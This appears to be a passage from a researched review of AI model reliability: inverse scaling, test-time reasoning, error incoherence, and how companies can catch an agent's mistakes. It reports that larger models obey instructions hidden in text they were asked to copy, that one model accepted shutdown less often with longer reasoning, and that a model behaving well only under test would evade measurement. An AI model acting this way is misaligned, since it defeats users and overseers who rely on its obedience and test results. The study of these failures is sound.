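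McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. Suppose a company keeps live customer records in a folder called "tmp" and tells its agent so. The agent might still treat the records as disposable, because its training data probably included thousands of scripts that empty folders with that name. Post-training did not reliably fix the problem. On the Resisting Correction task, the inverse trend was stronger in models that OpenAI and Anthropic had further trained using human ratings.

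On Prompt Injection, which asks models to copy sentences, performance rises and then falls as models get larger. The smallest models could not copy the sentences, somewhat larger ones could, and the largest increasingly followed instructions hidden in the sentences instead. The later decline was caused by better instruction following. This task was scored by the probability the model gave to the right continuation, while the other ten were scored by accuracy, so part of the decline could come from growing confidence in a wrong continuation that the model already preferred.

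A second proposed cause is imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text, as with TruthfulQA. The winning example was Modus Tollens, which tests a valid form of argument that people often reject. For example, if John has a pet, then he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. Larger models often answered that the conclusion was incorrect. The right answer was always "yes", so even a slight shift towards "no" could move a model's score from near 100% to near zero. The steep drop therefore exaggerates how much the models' reasoning changed.

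McKenzie and colleagues also place an earlier finding about code in this group. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, larger models wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but the gap between performance on buggy and clean prompts grew with model size. Buggy code in the training text tends to precede more buggy code, and larger models are better at continuing the pattern.

The third explanation is that some tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. NeQA asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A very small model can't follow the format, so it answers at random and gets about half the questions right. A bigger model can identify a beagle as a dog but answers as if the "not" were absent, so it does worse than chance. A still bigger model might handle the negation correctly, which would produce a U-shaped curve. Similarly, in Sig Figs, models asked to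 round a number to two significant figures often round it to two decimal places. Pattern Match Suppression asks for an unexpected ending to a repeating sequence, but a larger model may continue the pattern. Into the Unknown asks which of two facts would help to answer a question, but a larger model may choose a fact that only repeats the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model that misses a negation could do exactly what a user asked it to avoid.

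The last cause is a set of correct but misleading examples. Repetitive Algebra gives nine solved problems with the answer 39 and a tenth with the answer 35, then asks a question whose answer is 39. A model that copies the latest answer gets it wrong. Results were mixed, with some model families improving with size. Hindsight Neglect, the other task in this group, produced a clearer pattern.

### Judging a bet by its outcome

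In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and judges whether taking the bet was the right decision. The answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average result if someone took the same bet many times. The prompt contains ten solved examples before the test question. This table shows two of those examples and one test question.

| | Bet | Expected value | Outcome | Right decision? |
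|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| Example | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Test question | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

In all ten examples, people win the good bets and lose the bad ones, so a model could answer correctly either by working out the expected value or by checking whether the person won. The two rules give different answers to the test question, because David won $5 on a bet that would lose him almost $47 on average.

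The smallest models were right about half the time, which is what guessing would give. Accuracy fell below chance in models trained with around 10²² arithmetic operations. McKenzie and colleagues think that models of this size could pick up the pattern in the outcomes but did not work out the expected values. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. Google's PaLM models also recovered strongly, but the Anthropic and DeepMind models showed strong inverse scaling.

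The same confusion could affect an agent deciding whether to delete a folder. In the backup example, the expected loss from deleting without asking was far greater than the loss from asking, so deleting was the wrong decision even in the 98% of cases where nothing goes wrong. A company could accidentally reproduce the misleading pattern in Hindsight Neglect if it gave its agent examples of past decisions in which every good decision also ended well.

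### Recovery in larger models

Wei and colleagues at Google ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, using the contest's prompts and scoring. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. The table also includes GPT-4's results, which OpenAI shared with the organisers for five tasks and published separately for Hindsight Neglect.

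| Task | Proposed cause | PaLM, 1 to 540 billion parameters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Memorised text | U-shaped, largest still below smallest | – |
| Memo Trap | Memorised text | U-shaped, largest still below smallest | Below chance |
| Redefine | Memorised text | Inverse | – |
| Prompt Injection | Memorised text | Inverse | – |
| Modus Tollens | Imitation | U-shaped, largest still below smallest | Nearly perfect |
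| NeQA | Easier task | U-shaped, largest still below smallest | – |
| Sig Figs | Easier task | U-shaped | – |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Easier task | Inverse | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Easier task | Inverse | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | U-shaped | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | Improves with size | Nearly perfect |

Only four of the 11 tasks remained inverse, but recovery on some of the others was partial. McKenzie and colleagues object that the largest PaLM models still did worse than small ones on several tasks that Wei and colleagues count as U-shaped. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even the best model was close to chance, or much worse than chance, on some tasks. The U-shaped curves are also based on only four model sizes.

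GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, one of the four tasks on which PaLM kept getting worse with size. On Memo Trap, it was less accurate than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether it belongs to the same series as GPT-3, so these results can't show that size caused the improvements.

Changing the prompt helped too. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the scaling curves for the four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, performance on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, Redefine and NeQA improved steadily with size, and performance on Modus Tollens was almost perfect at every size. Performance on Memo Trap improved, but the largest model did slightly worse than the next largest. Someone had to write each example for a particular task, which most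 users will not do. The researchers suggested that performance recovers because only very large models can ignore the easier task and do the real one, but they did not test this.

McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to predict the model size at which performance on a given task would recover. They thought recovery most plausible for tasks with a distractor or misleading examples, because a more capable model could work out what the user wanted. They were less sure about tasks that conflict with memorised text, and they expected performance on Prompt Injection to keep getting worse unless developers gave models a clearer way to tell instructions from other text.

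### Declines during a single training run

Saved copies of one model from different points in its training differ only in how much text they have seen, whereas models of different sizes may differ in other ways. McKenzie and colleagues tested 15 such copies of Anthropic's models, the last saved after 400 billion tokens. On Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression, further training made models of every size worse. On Redefine, Memo Trap, Repetitive Algebra and Prompt Injection, the larger models improved and then got worse. Michaelov and Bergen also found inverse trends during a single training run.

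These results strengthen the case that pretraining can cause the failures, since the number of parameters did not change. The trend on Modus Tollens reversed several times at every model size, and the trend on Resisting Correction reversed more than once during the largest model's training. A developer who stopped training a little earlier or later could have released a model with different weaknesses.

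### Searching ordinary benchmarks

The contest was for tasks that would make larger models fail, so it cannot show how common such failures are. Two studies from 2026 looked for them in standard benchmarks. Both measured many models, picked out the questions or groups of questions on which smaller models did better, and then reported how much better the smaller models did on those questions.

Choosing cases because smaller models did better on them exaggerates the effect, much as choosing questions that today's models miss exaggerates next year's improvement. Smaller models will do better on some questions by luck, and that part of their lead would disappear on new questions about the same subjects. This regression to the mean affects genuine leads too, because the selected cases tend to be those in which luck also helped.

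*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more by an average of 28 percentage points. The larger models did better on 48% of the problems, and neither group was clearly better on most of the rest.

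Hakim selected problems on which the small models led by more than five points, then measured their lead using the same answers. This guarantees that all 115 problems favour small models, so that result is not evidence of a systematic effect, as the paper claims. Hakim did not check the result on new problems or on models left out of the selection. The text also gives the number of large models as 11, but the full list includes only four with 70 billion parameters or more. If four models each had an 80% chance of solving any problem, at least two would fail on about 18% of problems by luck alone, and a group of small models that averaged 70% would usually do better on those. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so luck would produce fewer cases than this, but it could still account for many of the 115.

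Hakim argues that large models write too much and that the extra text leads to errors. To test this, Hakim gave seven models the 115 problems again, with prompts that asked for short answers. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67% and the small models' fell by three points, which cut the gap from 44 points to 15. On the mathematics and advanced science problems, the large models moved ahead. Answers with no reasoning were less accurate than short ones, so some reasoning helped.

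Regression to the mean would produce a similar result. With the original prompts, each model always gave its most likely response, so repeating them reproduced the mistakes that had led Hakim to choose these problems. A new prompt could produce different answers. Compared with normal problems, large models had scored 29 points lower on the chosen ones and small models 11 points higher, so a new prompt should have changed the large models' scores more even if length had made no difference.

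The prompts differed in more than length, because the short multiple-choice prompt asked for a letter and the original did not. Hakim marked a response wrong if the scoring program could not find an answer in it. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Hakim also limited responses to 512 tokens, which would hurt any model that wrote at length. Two of the four "large" models in this experiment had 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, below the paper's cut-off for a large model.

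Hakim calls the 67% reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the large models in the experiment were partly chosen for their tendency to overthink. A better test would use the short prompts on all 1,485 problems, including those the large models had answered correctly. That would show whether short answers fix more mistakes than they cause.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, studied 19 models from four families, all of which accept images as well as text. They compared every pair of sizes within each family on every category with at least 20 questions, and counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In one of the strongest cases, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters got 84% of jigsaw questions right, against 62% for the 32-billion-parameter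 version.

Luck can easily produce a lead of five questions. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, a typical number for cases near the threshold, the smaller one will lead by at least five about 16% of the time. Saxena and colleagues chose and tested their cases on the same data, so they treat their significance tests as exploratory. Of the 375 cases, 133 passed the usual test for statistical significance, 54 still passed after a correction for testing 375 cases, and 16 passed after a correction for all 10,434 comparisons.

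Thirteen categories showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, mostly those that involve comparing several images or recognising what is in a scene. The six strongest cases on the visual benchmark BLINK persisted when the order of the answer options changed. Human raters who checked a sample of the larger models' errors judged 84% of them to be real mistakes rather than the result of faulty questions. These checks make it unlikely that luck explains all of these cases, though models from different families may have trained on similar data.

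When the researchers asked both models to reason step by step, the smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. The result reversed in 101 cases, but the smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96, about a quarter. Regression to the mean would predict some of this fall. Step-by-step reasoning also made the smaller model less accurate in 251 cases, and the larger model recovered only 44% of the questions it had originally lost. The 96 cases are better evidence than the original 375 because they met the five-question threshold twice, although on the same questions.

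Even so, the larger model did better in 75% of all comparisons. When Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in each family, the smaller one led by five or more in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Inverse scaling in these models mostly consists of particular skills getting worse from one size to the next. Models in a family can also differ in their training data and in the component that processes images, so the researchers do not claim that parameter count alone caused the declines.

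### Longer reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In one set-up, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they let each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. The second set-up gives weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more after it has already gone wrong.

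In the simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant numbers or computer code, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In a regression task, the model predicts students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study and sleep. In a third task, it solves logic puzzles with many connected clues. The table shows how accuracy changed with longer reasoning for the three models that Gema and colleagues examined most closely.

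| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant numbers | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Mostly stable | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, when the model chose its own length |
| Counting with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose when the researchers set the length | Little change |
| Predicting grades without examples | Fell when the researchers set the length | No clear trend | Partly fell when the researchers set the length |
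| Logic puzzles | Rose, fell and recovered when the researchers set the length; otherwise fell | Mostly no clear trend with set lengths; otherwise fell | Fell |

The Claude models tended to get distracted by irrelevant details, and their reasoning sometimes reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. OpenAI's models resisted distractions better but were more likely to misread questions that looked familiar. In one version, the prompt resembled the birthday paradox, a puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added more distractions, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. This is similar to the Prize tasks in which memorised text overrides the prompt.

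When predicting grades, Claude Opus 4 at first gave most weight to study hours, the best predictor. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were plausible but much less useful. Showing it examples of other students' real grades largely fixed this. On the logic puzzles, the shortest attempts tended to work through the clues in order, while the longest often tested too many possibilities and doubted correct deductions.

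Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted this fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and hardly changed for R1. These answers are stated preferences, so they bear less directly on honest mistakes.

Longer reasoning caused little decline on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning improved performance on most of them. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests also stayed high. Longer reasoning may help a model notice a word it missed, such as "not", but it can't improve an answer that is already right and may change it to a wrong one. The failures caused by model size therefore seem at least partly different from those caused by longer reasoning.

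Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out the problem, after existing tests had shown little sign of it. Their results show that longer reasoning can make a model worse and how it does so, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 and o3 are also more than a year old. The conditions are plausible, though. An agent looking for space on a full disk sees thousands of irrelevant file names, dates and log entries, and a longer investigation gives it more chances to read meaning into them.

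Saxena and colleagues describe a later study in which Bae and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in models that process images. Irrelevant details in the images lowered accuracy but did not make the models reason for longer, so visual distractions seem to work differently from distractions in text. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor warning sign for this kind of error.

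### Longer reasoning on factual questions

On factual questions, reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, as Mei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA showed.

Longer reasoning can still help with a question such as which of two composers was born first, if the model knows enough about their lives to work out the order. It can also help a model recognise that it does not know the answer, if its training rewards abstaining. But a model that neither knows the fact nor can look it up may only find more arguments for its first guess as it keeps reasoning. Errors also vary more between attempts as reasoning grows longer, so a second attempt may reveal errors that a longer first attempt would not. In the backup example, opening the folder would have helped the agent more than spending ten more minutes thinking about the folder's name.

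## Whether the remaining errors can be foreseen and caught

Larger models still make fewer errors than smaller ones on most tests. The harm from the remaining errors depends partly on whether someone can find them before they take effect.

### Four agents with the same error rate

Suppose a company tries four agents on the same 1,000 folders. Each agent decides which folders are safe to delete, and each is wrong about 20 of them, or 2%. Before an agent deletes anything, an employee can check its decision on any folder. Each check costs $5 and always catches the mistake if there is one.

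Agent A makes all its mistakes among 100 folders from an old file server that staff know is a mess. Agent B's mistakes could be anywhere, but 16 of the 20 fall among the 80 folders it is least confident about. Agent C gives inconsistent answers on 50 ambiguous folders, with a 40% chance of error each time it looks at one. Agent D is 99% confident in all 20 of its wrong decisions, makes them on ordinary-looking folders, and repeats them however often the company asks.

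| Agent | What the company checks | Cost of checks | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 100 folders from the old server | $500 | 0 |
| B | The 80 folders with the lowest confidence | $400 | 4 |
| C | Folders on which three attempts disagree (about 36) | $180 | About 3 |
| D | All 1,000 folders | $5,000 | 0 |

The company asks agent C about every folder three times. For each of the 50 ambiguous folders, there is a 72% chance that the three answers differ and a 6.4% chance that all three are wrong. With agent D, the company has no indication of which folders are wrong, so if it spent $500 checking folders at random, it would expect to find two of the 20 mistakes.

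### Errors on questions that look easy

People tend to check difficult work more carefully than easy work, which protects them only if a model makes its errors where they expect them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), which compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five types of task. The larger and more heavily post-trained models did better on difficult questions but still made mistakes on questions that people find easy. They also tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions they could not answer, which earlier models had often avoided. People who checked the answers accepted many of the wrong ones.

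In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's announcement of the study, researcher José Hernández-Orallo described the mismatch between models' performance and human ideas of difficulty as a main concern. Schellaert, quoted in AlphaGalileo's copy of the announcement, concluded that relying on users to correct errors is not the solution, because people trust models too much and fail to recognise wrong results at various levels of difficulty.

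Either finding would spoil the company's plan for agent A. Some mistakes would fall outside the 100 folders that staff thought were risky, and staff would miss some of the mistakes inside them. If they caught 80%, four mistakes would remain.

An outside expert, in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, praised the study and called the models' readiness to answer regardless of whether they are right a worrying trend. But the comparison between early and later models doesn't establish the cause, because both size and post-training changed. Some of the early models' avoidance may also not have been caution. A model without post-training often continues a text without answering the question in it, and a tester could easily record that as avoidance. Still, a rambling reply is safer than a plausible falsehood, because people are less likely to act on it.

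The models in the *Nature* paper were already ageing when it appeared, so Zhou and colleagues compiled dozens of examples from newer ones: OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These models also made errors that did not match the difficulty of the questions, attempted tasks beyond their ability and gave different answers when the wording changed. The examples, which the team calls anecdotal, show that these failures still occurred in late 2024 but not how common they were.

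Newer tests suggest that the shift away from declining to answer was not a lasting trend. On AA-Omniscience, Google's newer models abstain far more than Gemini 3 Pro did, while Anthropic's abstain less than before. Errors on easy questions are harder to track. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found near-maximum accuracy, with errors concentrated in two recognisable kinds of question. One kind needs Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a probability as evidence arrives, as when a doctor works out how likely a woman is to carry a haemophilia gene after she has had two unaffected sons. The other involves scientific knowledge that is still changing. A clinic could tell its staff to double-check both. But the test was multiple-choice and left few errors to analyse, and the researchers warn against treating its scores as a measure of clinical reliability.

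### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues measured several of the properties that would let a company catch an agent's errors. They tested 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in spring 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to simulated customers and can issue refunds or change bookings.

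Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model's settings allowed it, the team set it to always choose its most likely next token, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, or changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

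To score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on a task, they take its success rate *p* over the five runs and calculate

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five runs can't split evenly, so the score never reaches 0. The lowest expected average is 0.2, for an agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on every run.

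Scores were low for all 15 models, so agents often fail tasks they have shown they can do. They tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most coped well with faults and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others. This is a problem for companies, because customers will phrase the same refund request in different ways.

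Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its errors, also generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Where calibration improved but discrimination did not, the improvement would help the company decide whether to use an agent at all, but not which of its decisions to check.

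Agents also became better at following rules. On τ-bench, the most capable recent models broke the airline's rules least often, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The team found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of tackling a task. The scoring rule may also explain part of the result. A small model that fails a task all five times gets a perfect consistency score of 1. A larger model that solves it three times out of five is more useful but scores only 0.04. Smaller models' consistency helps the company only if they also succeed often enough to be worth using.

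Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on harder tasks, so self-assessments were weakest where people would most want them. Consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty, though the team had thought it might be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. The direction varied between models, so a user who learned from one model that hard tasks give erratic results could be wrong to expect the same from another.

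### How far the reliability scores can be trusted

The slight rise in overall reliability that Rabanser and colleagues reported came mostly from τ-bench and was barely visible on GAIA. How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how they defined overall reliability, which they calculated as an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness to changed conditions and predictability. They acknowledge that these choices are subjective and that other users might weight the parts differently.

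The measures are only partly independent of accuracy, although they are presented as independent. Predictability is one minus the Brier score, so it can rise when only accuracy improves. A model that always says 95% would score 0.64 at 60% accuracy and 0.82 at 80% accuracy. Consistency can fall as accuracy rises, as in the example of the small and large models, so a model that begins to solve tasks it used to fail may lose points. The two effects partly cancel, but nobody can tell from the overall score by how much. The finding that agents often fail tasks they can do is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the weighting.

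The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks. The original set had 50, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues left those out. When they compared the full and corrected sets, predictability improved more than any other part of reliability on the corrected set, mainly because calibration did. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gets the task right looks overconfident. But 26 tasks is few for measuring discrimination. An agent that solves 80% of them fails about five, and its discrimination score depends on how confident it was about those five.

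The printed formula for discrimination also gives no credit when a success and a failure have equal confidence, whereas the usual measure gives half credit. If the researchers' software follows the formula, an agent that reports 95% confidence on almost every task would score well below 0.5. Some of the recent decline in discrimination on GAIA could then come from models that report the same high confidence on most tasks.

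The team tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the results. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken rules, and some of its judgements may be wrong. The models always output the most likely token, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in use. The agents gave their confidence only after finishing, so a low figure would have come too late to stop a deletion.

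*Beyond accuracy* (2026) supports the case for repeated runs. It tested 12 models, three times each, as tools for automating medical assessments. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. It also cites a re-evaluation in which leaderboards based on a single run ranked at least one pair of models in the wrong order in 83% of cases. A failed run is easy to spot, but a confident wrong mark on a student's exam could pass unnoticed.

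Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need less reliability when a person reviews their work before it takes effect. They write that an agent succeeding on 90% of tasks and failing unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when it works alone. They point to coding assistants, which became widely used despite their imperfections because programmers check the code. The *Nature* study weakens this argument, since the people in it failed to catch many wrong answers. Review is a stronger safeguard when the reviewer has a quick independent test, such as running the code, than when they can only judge how convincing the answer looks.

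### Random and repeated error

Hägele and colleagues calculate error incoherence by having a model attempt the same question at least 30 times. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the attempts scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance as a fraction of total error, which is bias squared plus variance.

The calculation is simplest for a task that an agent either passes or fails, such as fixing a bug so that an automated test runs without errors. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1. If the agent passes a fraction *p* of its attempts, then

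error = 1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

where the first term is bias squared and the second is variance.

| Passes in ten attempts | Error | Bias squared | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For several bugs, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Suppose one agent fixes each of ten bugs 60% of the time, while another always fixes six and never fixes the other four. Both fail 40% of the time, but the first has an error incoherence of 60% and the second has an error incoherence of 0%. The first agent resembles agent C, whose mistakes show up on a second attempt, and the second resembles agent D.

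They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on GPQA, MMLU, the coding benchmark SWE-bench and a set of questions about AI risk. When they sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, incoherence rose with reasoning length. But models reason for longer about harder questions, so this comparison can't separate reasoning length from difficulty. The team therefore split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate overall but substantially more incoherent. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

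Higher reasoning budgets improved performance and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think a higher budget may give models more chance to notice and correct their own errors. Incoherence rose by much more than this reduction when models reasoned for longer unprompted, so an unusually long attempt is more of a warning sign than a high reasoning budget.

One study tested the effect of model size by grouping MMLU questions according to how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, incoherence fell on easy questions because variance shrank faster than bias. It tended to rise on the hardest questions, where bias shrank faster, though the researchers call this rise noisy.

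The trend was clearer in small networks trained to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. As the networks grew, they improved faster at heading for the right point than at moving there steadily. Every step in that task has a known right answer, so it is very different from an agent's task of tidying a disk.

### Objections to the measure

Critics of the paper's first version objected that incoherence is a fraction and so doesn't measure the amount of error. A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would be almost completely incoherent by this measure, though it would hardly ever fail. A broken program that gave the same wrong answer to everything would be perfectly coherent. In the table above, the agent that fixes the bug nine times out of ten likewise has the highest incoherence. Hägele and colleagues reply that they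 wanted to measure what errors look like, separately from how often they occur. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" to make clear that the measure concerns only errors.

The critics also questioned what the results show about wrong goals. The paper links bias to steady pursuit of the wrong goal, but a small model that always fails a physics question may not know the physics. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment were inaccurate rather than badly motivated, so the fall in bias with size does not show that larger models acquire better goals. Hägele and colleagues answer that a system pursuing a wrong goal would fail consistently, which the measure would record as bias. That is true only if the system pursues the goal during the test. If it behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested, it would add no errors to the measured bias or variance.

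Critics said the paper's summary overstated the evidence on model size, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of its comparisons. The revised paper says the effect of size depends on the experiment. It still concludes that scale alone is unlikely to remove random errors, and the data support this weaker claim fairly well.

The finding on reasoning length has held up better, but it has a rival explanation. For some questions, short arguments may make only one answer seem plausible, while long arguments can make several seem plausible. Longer attempts would then reach more varied answers because of the question, whatever model was reasoning. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question does not rule this out. This explanation would be a serious problem for a theory of how models think, but less of one for a company that only wants to know when to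 distrust an answer, since long attempts would vary more under either explanation.

To catch honest mistakes, the company also needs to know whether another attempt would produce a different answer. This matters more than whether bias comes from a wrong goal or from missing knowledge.

### When repeated attempts and voting help

Averaging independent attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts but does not change the bias. The agent that passed six times out of ten had a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24. Averaging four attempts would cut the variance to 0.06, and averaging 32 would cut it to less than 0.01, but the squared bias would stay at 0.16. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32.

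In a vote, the company takes the most common answer. This can remove the error or make it worse, depending on which answer the model favours. The table shows how often a vote is right when there are two possible answers and the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Three votes | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
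| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote over repeated attempts can find the right one as long as it is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right date 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many dates, a vote will usually recover the right date. If 60% of attempts give the same wrong date, adding attempts makes that date more likely to win.

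Agent C was right 60% of the time on its 50 ambiguous folders. A vote of three would lower its expected mistakes from 20 to about 18, whereas sending disagreements to a person left about three. Repeated attempts are therefore often more useful for finding doubtful cases than for settling them. Kalai and colleagues used them this way on SimpleQA by having models answer each question twice. Their figures work out to a drop in wrong answers of about two-thirds for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been the ones it was surest of, which a second attempt is least likely to catch.

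Comparing answers from different companies' models may not catch these errors, because the models can make the same mistakes. In the medical genetics test, models from separate families chose the same wrong answers on the hardest questions, as well as the same right ones. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the same associations or trained on overlapping text, though they could not tell which. A clinic that accepted the five models' unanimous answers would have gained little protection on the hardest questions. Agreement is better evidence on questions where models have been seen to disagree when wrong.

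A chatbot can easily answer a question 32 times, but an agent that has deleted a folder can't try again. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical when an agent acts in the world. The company could still have the agent make its decision several times before acting, provided that the attempts only read files. Varying the instructions would make this a stronger test, because Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording instructions exposed weaknesses in many models that faults and changed formats did not. If the agent agrees to delete the folder when asked to "free some space", but objects when asked whether every file in it exists elsewhere, the company has a reason to check the folder first.

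None of this would help if every attempt relied on the same misleading evidence, such as the folder names in the backup example. Another attempt helps most when it uses a source the others did not, such as the contents of the files, the log of the backup job or the person who set it up.

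## What tests can show about rare and costly errors

A company can catch an agent's mistakes by repeating its decisions or checking the ones it is least confident about, as long as the mistakes happen often enough to reveal a pattern. If an agent wrongly deletes one folder in 100,000, nearly every test now in use would miss the error, but at that rate a service whose agents delete a million folders a year would lose about ten that mattered.

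### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the company watches an agent make 1,000 deletions and finds no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run over *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound because an agent with a higher error rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

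After 1,000 deletions without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%. At that rate, with the $50,000 loss from the backup example, each deletion would have an expected loss of $150, or 30 times the $5 cost of asking. Deleting without asking makes sense only if the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, and showing that takes about 30,000 error-free trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, or about 474,000 if one of them fails.

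| Test | Questions or tasks | Upper bound if a model made no errors |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, corrected airline tasks | 26 | 11% |
| GAIA | 165 | 1.8% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 0.07% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.025% |
| Needed for 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.001% |

Running the same tasks again adds less information than it seems to. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 attempts, but if an agent always passes or always fails a given task, the four extra runs add no information. The trials must also resemble real use. A thousand error-free deletions on tidy test servers are little evidence of how an agent will behave on a server where a backup job has stopped partway.

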